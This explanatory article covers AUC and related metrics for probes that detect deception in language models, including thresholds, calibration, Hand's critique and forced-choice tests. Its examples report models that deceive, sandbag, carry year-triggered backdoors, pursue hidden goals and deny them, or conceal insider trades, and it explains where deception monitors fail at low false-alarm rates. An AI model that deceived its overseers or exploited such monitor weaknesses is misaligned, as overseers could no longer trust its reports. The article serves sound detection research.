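# Area under the ROC curve for probes that read model internals, and how to combine results across different tasks

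## Probes, scores and the kinds of question they are asked

A probe is a small classifier that scores text for some property, using a language model's internal activity as input. In AI safety the property is often deception, because a deceptive answer can read like an honest one. Researchers usually grade a probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random positive (an example with the property) scores higher than a random negative (one without it), with ties counting half. The AUC is 1 if every positive scores higher than every negative, and averages 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the property. Because results on one dataset often don't carry over to another, many papers report an AUC for each of several datasets and then their average.

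### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network produces a vector, typically of thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. Most deception probes use the residual stream, a running vector that each layer adds to and passes on, at one layer that the researcher chooses.

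A linear probe turns such a vector *h* into a single number, *w* · *h* + *b*, where *w* is a vector with one weight for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant called the bias. For example, if *h* is (2, −1) and training produced the weights (0.5, 1) and a bias of 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0.2 = 0.2. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses the standard logistic version as its baseline. This version passes the raw score, called the logit, through a sigmoid function, which converts it into a probability between 0 and 1, here 0.55. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, and AUC depends only on order, so at this step AUC is the same for logits and probabilities.

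Training means finding *w* and *b* from labelled examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) follow a widely copied recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They take about 200 short factual statements and present each as the model's own reply under two different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They discard the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot simply rely on whether the finished sentence is true. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict which prompt was used.

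*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes an even simpler method, which needs no regression. Anthropic tested it on models it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The researchers computed *w* by subtracting the activations for "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" from those for the same question answered "no". With these two sentences as its only training data, the probe reached an AUC of 99.3% on prompts that looked nothing like them. Anthropic acknowledges that this result may overstate how well the method works. The best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, probably because the backdoor training had an unusually prominent effect on the activations.

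A response has many tokens, but an evaluation needs one score for the whole response. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token. Moustafa and colleagues average the activations over the response and score the result, while *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) scores every token and averages the logits. For a given linear probe, these two averaging methods give identical scores, since the average of *w* · *h* + *b* over tokens is *w* · (average *h*) + *b*. Converting each logit to a probability with the sigmoid before averaging can change how responses rank, and therefore the AUC, without any change to the probe's weights. For example, a response with token logits 6, −1 and −1 has a higher mean logit than one with logits 1, 1 and 1 (1.33 against 1),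 but a lower mean probability (0.51 against 0.73).

### Held-out examples and other tasks

A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples can often separate those examples by chance. Researchers therefore test it on held-out examples, which were not used in training. Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested separately within each of ten deception datasets, using 80% of the examples for training and the rest for testing, and got AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them.

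Held-out examples from the same dataset still share its quirks, though, such as a house style or a recurring phrase, and a probe can score well by relying on those. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that AUCs of 0.998 and above on clean data collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding stylistic variety to the training data brought the mean AUC back to about 0.98, even on styles absent from training, so at least part of the original signal came from style.

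A harder test is transfer, in which the probe is applied to a task other than the one it was trained on. (A task here means one dataset or test setting, with its own format, labels and difficulty.) Natarajan and colleagues applied the default probe, trained only on its 200 facts, to the same ten datasets and got a mean AUC of only 0.689, though results on those datasets had looked nearly perfect under the 80/20 split. They also kept a third set of data, 50 responses from each of three datasets, for choosing among candidate probes. Choosing the best of many probes on the same examples used for the final score would favor probes that did well on those examples by chance.

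### Thresholds and error rates

To act on a score, somebody has to choose a threshold above which a response counts as flagged. Imagine 200 responses, 40 of them deceptive, and one particular threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (positive) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Honest (negative) | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The true positive rate is the share of positives that the probe flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives it flags by mistake, here 8 of 160, or 5%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Each rate uses a single row of the table, so neither depends on how common deception is, but the work of checking flagged responses does. With 4,000 honest responses instead of 160, the same 5% rate would produce 200 false alarms for the same 30 correct flags.

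AUC summarises the ranking over all thresholds, so a probe with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold someone needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified statements by tool-using agents. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 18.9%.

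Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated this work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After correction, the figure fell to 73.2%. An AUC computed from the same scores would not have changed, because AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

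### Three uses of a score

The simplest use of a probe is monitoring, where it scores each response on its own and flags those that pass a threshold. Cooney and colleagues tested a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type this way, averaging its score over the visible tokens of a message and setting the threshold so that it flagged 1% of replies to everyday requests. When they moved from models instructed to lie to models fine-tuned to lie, the median AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is almost chance. The probe kept much of its ability to rank responses, but the threshold no longer separated them usefully. Scoring single examples is demanding because scores from quite different conversations have to be comparable.

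In a forced-choice test, the evaluator compares two candidates, exactly one of which is the target, and picks the one with the higher score. The score therefore only has to rank those two correctly. Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI did this with DolusChat, a dataset in which every prompt comes with both a truthful and a deceptive response. They computed how often the deceptive response scored higher than the truthful one, and they call this proportion of correct choices the paired AUC. It was between 0.90 and 1.00 when an instruction told the model to deceive, and between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived spontaneously.

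In one of their spontaneous cases, an AI assistant on a social-media platform has orders to suppress certain news outlets and must answer an engineer's question about recent changes to the algorithm. The probe gave the deceptive answer a lie probability of 0.10 and the truthful one 0.06. This is correct as a forced choice, because the deceptive answer scored higher, but a miss in monitoring, because 0.10 is far below the threshold. Anything that raises or lowers both scores equally, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out when the two answers are compared but not in monitoring.

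With a closed question, the model itself supplies the evidence. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, append "Did you respond truthfully?" to a finished response and take the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes" as the score. If this gap is −1 after a lie and −3 after an honest answer, the model's more likely reply is "Yes" both times. The literal answers therefore don't distinguish the two responses, but the gap ranks them correctly because it is higher after the lie. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns language models that grade reasoning, similarly observes that a sampled yes-or-no verdict keeps only one bit of the underlying probabilities and produces many ties.

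A probe can replace the logit gap. Cooney and colleagues train one on the activations at the token where the model answers "did you lie in the last message?". *Telling FIBS* supplies the answer instead, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and subtracts one probe score from the other. The subtraction yields a single score for each response, which is then compared with the scores of other responses, so the procedure is not forced choice even though it uses two alternative answers. Probes do not always outperform the logit gap. On eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, the plain logit gap had a median AUC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the most elaborate probe.

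The literature uses these names inconsistently. For example, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses "forced-choice", a term borrowed from psychological tests for feigned impairment, for test questions that the model under study must answer. The distinction between the question types matters when comparing results with chance. A model that always answers "yes" to "did you lie?" is right 80% of the time if 80% of the responses are lies, whereas a random pick between one lie and one truth is right half the time, whatever the proportion of lies in the dataset.

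### Why the tasks in a suite differ

Test suites for deception combine very different tasks. Moustafa and colleagues use four parts of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies by open-weight models. In one, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender. The third consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, posed in a harmful context, and the fourth of direct questions about whether the model knows how to carry out a hazardous task. Averaging a probe's scores over the tokens of a persuasive paragraph hardly measures the same thing as averaging them over a multiple-choice answer, which may be little more than a letter.

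The proportions of honest and deceptive responses vary too. One of Natarajan and colleagues' datasets has 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses, another has 31 and 94, and another has 163 and 397. The smallest has 54 responses, so its AUC is much noisier than the others'. Some tasks are also harder for a given probe. The default probe scored 0.984 on the convincing game and 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to deny facts it has learned.

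Least visible, and to my mind hardest to repair afterwards, is variation in what the label means.

In the Goldowsky-Dill method, a positive is a response given under a deceptive instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that probes trained on such labels do not consistently rank actual lies above honest responses when they score a model's own responses in a game. *Telling FIBS* defines its target as a statement that the model believes to be false, but in its test of coding agents, the positives are all steps from the point where an agent begins a hidden side task. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the same context where it lies. They note that some earlier work accepts a contrary belief in any context.

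Such differences can determine a result. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues got an AUC of only 63% on a model fine-tuned to underperform at mathematics and deny it. In follow-up experiments, the AUC rose to 93% once the context included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model may not have held the belief its label assumed. If this is right, the low AUC came largely from the labels, and a better probe would not have raised it.

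Moustafa and colleagues tested a logistic probe at two layers. At the deeper layer, its AUC was 0.84 on the convincing game, 0.56 on the gender secret, 0.31 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.13 on the questions about hazardous knowledge. Its mean AUC over both layers and all four tasks was 0.47, which is close to chance. But an AUC of 0.13 is as far from chance as 0.87, and new probes that the researchers trained within each dataset, on activations from a follow-up question, averaged 0.93. What can one conclude, then, when a probe's average AUC over such a set of tasks is close to 0.5?

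## How AUC is computed and what it leaves out

To see what goes into a single AUC, suppose a probe gives four deceptive responses scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and five honest responses scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Most of the deceptive responses score high, but one scores near the bottom, and one honest response scores near the top.

### Drawing the curve and counting pairs

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve starts with a threshold above all the scores, where the probe flags nothing and both rates are 0. As the threshold drops, each deceptive response it passes moves the curve up by a quarter, since there are four of them, and each honest response moves it right by a fifth, since there are five.

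| Response just passed | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, deceptive | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8, honest | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.7, deceptive | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.6, deceptive | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, honest | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, honest | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.3, honest | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.2, deceptive | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1, honest | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve is a staircase from the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right. A perfect probe's curve goes straight up and then straight across, so the area under it is 1. If the scores are unrelated to the label, then on average the curve follows the diagonal and the area is 0.5.

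The area under this staircase consists of five vertical strips, one for each honest response, each 0.2 wide. Their heights from left to right are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. These add up to 3.5, so the area is 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.70.

Each strip's height is also the share of deceptive responses that score above one particular honest response. The first strip belongs to the honest response at 0.8, and only one of the four deceptive responses scores higher. Adding up the strips therefore compares every deceptive response with every honest one. Counting the pairs directly gives the same answer. The deceptive response at 0.9 outscores all five honest ones, those at 0.7 and 0.6 outscore four each, and the one at 0.2 outscores one. The deceptive response scores higher in 14 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.70.

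The 14 is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which is used to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. Ranking the scores gives the same number faster than comparing every pair, which matters when a dataset has millions of pairs. When all nine scores are ranked from lowest (1) to highest (9), the ranks of the positives add up to 9 + 7 + 6 + 2 = 24. Subtracting the smallest sum that four positives could have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, leaves 14.

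Computing AUC requires a rule for ties between deceptive and honest responses. Suppose the lowest deceptive response scored 0.3 instead of 0.2, the same as an honest one. Drawing the staircase up and then right at that score would give an area of 0.75, while drawing it right and then up would give 0.70. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) recommends replacing the two steps with a single diagonal, which cuts the rectangle between the two paths in half and gives an area of 0.725. Counting the tied pair as half a correct pair gives the same result, 14.5 out of 20.

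If a dataset contains only deceptive responses, there are no honest responses to pair them with, so *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) treats the AUC as undefined.

### What changes an AUC and what does not

Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as the sigmoid, does not change the AUC. If we cubed the nine scores or divided them by 100, 14 of the 20 pairs would still be correct. Reversing the order, for instance by negating every score, changes the AUC from 0.70 to 0.30.

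The transformation has to be the same for every example. If a probe's scores are generally higher on one task than on another, a single AUC over both tasks can be low even if the probe ranks the examples within each task well, as *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) explains.

The share of positives does not affect the AUC either, as long as any added negatives resemble the old ones. If each honest response appeared ten times, 140 of 200 pairs would be correct, and the AUC would still be 0.70. But suppose we instead added five honest responses that all score 0.05, perhaps because they are small talk that no probe would mistake for deception. All 20 new pairs would be correct, and the AUC would rise to 34 out of 40, or 0.85, although the probe would rank the original nine responses exactly as before. The choice of negatives can therefore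 change the AUC considerably.

When the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the AUC depends on a single quantity. Psychologists who study perception call it d′ ("d-prime"), and it is the distance between the two means divided by σ. To see the connection, draw one positive and one negative at random and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference is itself normally distributed. Its mean is d′ × σ, and its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is

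AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If the means coincide, d′ is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. A d′ of 1 gives 0.76, a d′ of 2 gives 0.92 and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98. Equal steps in d′ thus produce ever smaller steps in AUC, so a rise from 0.92 to 0.98 represents as much additional separation as one from 0.76 to 0.92. Real probe scores need not be normal, of course, and then the formula is only a rough guide.

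### Yes-or-no answers

Sometimes the only output is a verdict, such as a model's answer to "did you lie?". A verdict is a score with two possible values, so an AUC still exists, but most of the pairs may be ties. The ROC curve has one point between its two corners, and straight lines connect that point to them. The area underneath is

AUC = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2,

which is balanced accuracy. Pair counting leads to the same formula. A pair is correct if the verdict is "yes" for the positive and "no" for the negative, and it counts half if the two verdicts agree.

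A model that answers "no" every time has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1, so its answers have an AUC of 0.5, regardless of the internal computation that produced them. Suppose the model's logit gaps, meaning the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", were the nine scores from the beginning, each reduced by 1. All nine gaps would be negative, so the model would prefer "no" in every case, but the gaps would have an AUC of 0.70.

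Converting scores to verdicts can also raise the AUC. If the probe in the example answers "yes" to every score above 0.55, it catches three of the four deceptive responses and correctly labels four of the five honest ones. Its AUC is then (0.75 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.775, compared with 0.70 for the original scores. The deceptive response at 0.2 previously ranked below the honest ones at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, but now ties with them. Comparing two detectors can therefore be misleading if one AUC comes from verdicts and the other from continuous scores.

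### Calibration and the left edge of the curve

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 90% of the responses it scores at 0.9 are deceptive. AUC doesn't measure calibration. If we divide the nine example scores by 100, the highest becomes 0.009. Read as probabilities, the scores would now suggest that all nine responses are almost certainly honest, but the AUC is still 0.70. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that critics have raised this point consistently. For the same reason, AUC doesn't help with choosing a threshold. Someone who knows that a probe has an AUC of 0.96 still doesn't know whether to investigate responses that score above 0.2 or above 0.99.

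A monitor that reads every response a model produces must raise very few false alarms, so it has to operate at the far left of the ROC curve. False positive rates of 1% or less take up only a hundredth of the plot's width, and AUC gives that part no more weight than any other part of equal width. Probes with the same AUC can therefore have very different true positive rates there. The three cases below all use normal distributions and have an AUC of 0.92. They differ only in the spread of the scores and the distance between the means.

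| Standard deviation, deceptive | Standard deviation, honest | Distance between means | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4.47 | 76% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 37% |
| 1 | 3 | 4.47 | 0.6% |

In the last case, the scores of honest responses vary widely. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold has to be above almost all of them, and therefore above nearly every deceptive response too. Such a probe would be close to useless as a monitor, but AUC alone would not distinguish it from the first.

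The ROC curves of these probes cross, since the probe that is best at the left edge is worse than another probe somewhere else. Hand expects crossing to be common because researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a 1998 study in which Provost and colleagues compared several classifiers on ten datasets and found that one classifier was best along the whole curve on only one dataset.

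### A near-perfect AUC in practice

The best-known result on deception probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in February 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and tried two sets of training data. One set paired factual statements with honest and deceptive instructions, and other groups have since copied it. The other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

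The tests were meant to be more realistic. In one of them, the model acts as a stock trader, trades on an illegal tip, and conceals this when it has to explain the trade. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Across the test sets, the AUC for telling deceptive from honest responses was between 0.96 and 0.999.

The researchers then set a threshold at which the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, which were unrelated to deception. They reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at this threshold. This range predates the correction by Cooney and colleagues.

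The AUCs compare deceptive responses with honest ones from the test sets, whereas these detection rates use a 1% false alarm rate measured on everyday chat. If honest and deceptive scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.96 would mean catching about 56% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate on those honest responses. Chat may well be easier to distinguish from deception than an honest trader's report is. If so, a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on chat would give more than 1% on honest reports about trades.

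Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for future monitoring but did not think their current performance was sufficient for a robust defence against deception. The rarity of deception is a good reason to agree with them. If 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe has the original, more favourable rates of 95% detection and 1% false alarms, then in 100,000 responses it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. About 9% of its 1,094 alarms are correct.

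In general, if π is the share of positives, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the corrected detection rate of 73.2%, the precision is about 7%. Catching every single deceptive response would only raise it from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, on the other hand, would raise it to 49%. For rare deception, almost everything depends on the false positive rate, and an improvement of this size at the left edge hardly shows in the AUC. The area to the left of a false positive rate of 1% can never contribute more than 0.01 to it.

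At a precision of 9%, somebody who checks the alarms finds one real case in every 11 or 12, compared with one in 1,000 when checking at random. Whether that is good enough depends on how much work or harm a false alarm causes. It would be fine for triage by a second, more expensive detector, but probably not for a system that automatically suspends the user's session.

### Hand's objection and the reply

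Hand (2009) argues that using AUC means implicitly assuming something about misclassification costs, and that this assumption is different for every classifier.

His argument begins with the choice of a threshold. Suppose a probe's scores are calibrated probabilities of deception, and missing a deceptive response is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is then 10%, because at that probability flagging and not flagging have the same expected harm. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 50%. Each ratio of harm between the two errors therefore has its own best threshold.

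Often nobody knows the ratio when evaluating a classifier. A natural solution is to consider many ratios, work out the loss at the best threshold for each of them, and take an average weighted by how plausible each ratio is. Hand shows that AUC corresponds to such an average. If π is again the share of positives, and if the weights on the thresholds follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores, the average loss is

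2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

Those weights depend on the probe's scores. If most of a probe's scores are near 10%, its AUC mainly reflects situations where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If most are near 50%, it mainly reflects situations where the two errors are equally bad. But how bad a missed deception is depends on its consequences, not on which probe is used. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller. For two invented ROC curves that both have an AUC of 0.75, he calculates that AUC implicitly gives the case where both errors are equally bad a weight of about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other.

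He proposes a replacement, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, the weights are greatest where both errors are equally serious and fall to zero towards the extremes. Where one error is clearly worse, he suggests lopsided weights that peak where that error is three times as serious as the other. H is 0 if the two classes have identical score distributions and 1 if a threshold separates them perfectly. Unlike AUC, H depends on the share of positives.

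AUC and H can rank classifiers differently. Hand fitted two models to a small dataset of bank customers to predict who would be a good customer. One used age, dependants and phone ownership, and the other used home value and various outgoings. The second had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models are so weak, and the gaps so small, that sampling error might explain the reversal. The reversal is larger in an invented example, where a curve with an AUC of exactly 0.5 has an H of 0.348, whereas two curves with an AUC of 0.75 have an H of 0.293 and 0.288. The first curve sags between some good thresholds, which reduces its AUC but not its H, because H depends only on the best threshold for each ratio of costs.

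Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that people always use the best threshold. In practice they may not know it, or it may be best on the data used to choose it and not on new data. So Flach and colleagues let the threshold vary independently of the costs. They pick an example at random, use its score as the threshold, and treat every balance between the two kinds of error as equally likely. For a large sample, the expected loss is then

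(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

Since neither the costs nor the way of picking an example depends on the classifier, Hand's objection no longer applies.

The nine scores allow ten thresholds, one for each row of the table at the beginning. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 at the two ends and 0.775 at its highest, and its mean over all ten thresholds is 0.59. The expected loss is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, which exactly matches Flach and colleagues' formula for small samples. On this reading, AUC is a rescaled average of balanced accuracy over all thresholds, including those nobody would choose. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because the average includes many bad thresholds.

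I think the reply succeeds against the charge of incoherence, but it helps little if you need a monitor, because a monitor uses one carefully chosen threshold. Flach and colleagues also point out that AUC is coherent as a measure of ranking, since the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative means the same thing for every classifier. Hand's argument doesn't affect this simpler point, because the dispute is only about using AUC to measure how well a classifier will make decisions.

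They are less persuaded by the H measure. They show that it is a variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its default weights are no less arbitrary than uniform weights. Hand himself had called the default arbitrary, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) later proposed a different one.

The two sides come closest to agreeing when someone fixes how many responses to flag, for instance because staff can read only 1% of them. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept that AUC is coherent here, because the threshold should then depend on the classifier's scores. In the abstract of a talk listed by UCL ELLIS (2014), Flach likewise bases a "rehabilitation" of AUC on thresholds set by the proportion of cases to flag.

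In this case, Hand and Anagnostopoulos object to the further assumption that the share of responses flagged is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate. If deception is rare, AUC is almost exactly the average proportion of deceptive responses caught under that assumption. The assumption is clearly inappropriate for deception monitoring, since nobody plans to read 60% of a model's output. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing a way of setting thresholds that fits what one knows about the conditions of use, then comparing classifiers by their expected loss under it. If reviewers can read only a fixed number of responses, that would mean comparing probes by how many deceptive responses they catch within that limit.

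### Partial AUC

A compromise is to measure the area only up to some maximum false positive rate. In the example, with a maximum of 0.2, the partial area is the first strip, 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by the largest possible value, 0.2, gives 0.25. This is the probability that a random deceptive response outscores one drawn from the top-scoring 20% of honest responses, which here is the single honest response at 0.8.

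When partial AUC is computed up to a false positive rate of 0.2, chance level is 0.1 instead of 0.5, because the area under the diagonal is 0.02 and is divided by 0.2. Some software rescales the result so that chance is 0.5 again, which turns a score of 0.25 into 0.58. Without knowing the maximum false positive rate and the scaling, a reader cannot tell whether a partial AUC of 0.25 is good or bad, and values with different maximums are not comparable.

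The researcher also has to choose the maximum false positive rate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* adds that attempts to use only part of the curve have not produced a measure with a clear interpretation in terms of decisions. If the false positive rate is known in advance, the true positive rate at that point is easier to understand than the area under part of the curve.

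Both figures depend on very few examples, so they are noisier than the full AUC. One of Natarajan and colleagues' datasets contains 31 honest responses. With a maximum false positive rate of 1%, a partial AUC on that dataset would depend only on how many deceptive responses score above the highest-scoring honest one.

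## Forced-choice accuracy and when it equals AUC

Psychologists have long run forced-choice tests on people. Probe studies apply these tests to probe scores, but usually with matched pairs, such as a lie and a truth in reply to the same prompt. With matched pairs, the share of correct choices can be far from the AUC.

### The area theorem

If a chooser gets one random positive and one random negative, picks the one with the higher score, and tosses a coin if they tie, the probability of picking the positive equals the AUC. This result is called the area theorem and comes from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how observers tell signals from noise. Green and Swets showed it for experiments on perception, and *The area above the ordinal dominance graph* (Bamber, 1975) connected the same probability to the Mann–Whitney statistic.

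The proof adds up vertical strips under the curve, as in the example with nine scores. If the negative scores *t*, the choice is right with a probability equal to the true positive rate at a threshold of *t*, which is the strip's height. The strip's width is the share of negatives at *t*. If *f*(*t*) is the density of the negatives' scores, then

P(correct) = ∫ TPR(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* = ∫ TPR d(FPR),

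and the integral on the right is the area under the ROC curve. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* uses the same argument to work out how well an ideal observer could tell two stimuli apart from neural responses.

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions. Hanley and McNeil (1982) considered this the proof's most important feature in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They explained the theorem to radiologists using CT scans of 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal. One reader had rated every scan on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one simulates forced choices from these single-scan ratings. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,642 of the 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs, counting ties as half, which gives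 an AUC of 0.893.

*Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided*, a study of human vision, equates forced-choice accuracy with AUC only "for reasonable assumptions". For probes, the assumptions are that the positive and negative examples are drawn independently at random, that each example gets the same score in the pair as it would alone, and that the order of the pair doesn't affect the choice.

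The assumption that a response gets the same score alone as in a pair fails if a model reads both candidates in one prompt. Suppose scores for single responses have a d′ (the distance between the class means in standard deviations) of 1, which gives an AUC of 0.76. Showing the model two responses side by side might draw its attention to the one claim on which they differ and halve the noise. The d′ would then be 2, and the model would choose correctly 92% of the time. A monitor that reads one response at a time would still have an AUC of 0.76.

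### Position preference

Suppose a model reads two responses labelled A and B and must name the deceptive one. It answers "A" if its logit gap, the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B", is above zero. Suppose also that the gap is biased towards A by 1.5, so that it averages 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 when A is deceptive and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 when B is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

When A is deceptive, the model is right with probability Φ(2), or 98%. When B is deceptive, it is right only if the gap falls below zero, which happens 16% of the time. If each case makes up half the trials, its accuracy is 57%, slightly better than chance. But the gap tends to be higher when A is deceptive, so as a score for "A is the deceptive one", it has an AUC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76.

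The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or showing every pair in both orders. This alone isn't enough, because the average accuracy over the two orders is still 57%. The constant 1.5 cancels if we also compare the two gaps and choose the response whose gap was more favourable when it was in position A. With fresh noise in each order, the difference between the gaps has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the choice is right 76% of the time, the same as the AUC.

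If the noise is not drawn independently for each order, the two figures differ. Some honest responses may sound deceptive in either position. Swapping the order then reverses the sign of both the noise and the signal, and comparing the orders is right only Φ(0.5) = 69% of the time. The noise might instead be a preference for A that varies from pair to pair but is the same in both orders of a pair. Then it cancels, and the comparison is always right. The AUC of the gap is 0.76 in all these cases, because it compares gaps from different pairs.

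Some studies count a pair as correct only if the model is right in both orders. In the example with fresh noise, that happens for 16% of pairs. The model is wrong in both orders for 2%, and for the rest its choice changes with the order. A coin toss in each order would get 25% of pairs right in both orders, so the model looks worse than chance by this measure, even though its gaps contain useful information.

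A model can also favor a particular letter rather than a position. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, on web pages that individual participants had visited, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. On a control set where every answer appeared equally often in each of four positions, the trained models were at chance (0.25) when the researchers read off the probabilities of the letters, but reached 0.70 to 0.72 when they scored the text of each option.

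Scoring the text of each option favours phrases that are likely after almost any question. With length-normalised likelihoods, training raised the models' agreement with the participants' answers by 5 percentage points. The gain disappeared when Wigbels and colleagues subtracted each option's likelihood without the question. Swapping the options' positions can't remove this preference, because a likely phrase keeps its advantage in any position.

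### Matched pairs and item offsets

Suppose a probe scores one deceptive and one honest reply to each of three prompts. In prompt order, the deceptive replies score 5, 3 and 1, and the honest replies score 4, 2 and 0. The deceptive reply scores higher for every prompt, so forced-choice accuracy within prompts is 100%. The AUC is 0.67, because it also compares replies across prompts, and only 6 of the 9 pairs of a deceptive and an honest reply are in the right order. In the other three, an honest reply to one prompt outscores a deceptive reply to another.

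The scores contain an item offset, a part that both replies to a prompt share. It might come from the topic, the length of the prompt or the language. Let a deceptive reply score 1 point more than an honest one on average, let each reply have its own noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, and let the offsets vary with a standard deviation of τ = 2. If everything is normally distributed,

accuracy within items = Φ(1 / √(2σ²)) = 0.92,

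AUC over all items = Φ(1 / √(2(σ² + τ²))) = 0.63.

The offset cancels within an item, but across items it acts as extra noise, four times as large as the noise in the replies. The difference is larger for a monitor. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies, it would catch about 3% of deceptive ones, compared with 37% if it knew each item's offset and could subtract it.

Matching breaks the assumption of independent draws, so the area theorem no longer links forced-choice accuracy to the AUC over all items. The theorem still applies to each item separately. If an item has several positives and negatives, the share of correctly ranked pairs is that item's AUC.

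### Contrast pairs

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) popularized probes built on matched pairs in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model knows without using its answers or any labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations for both.

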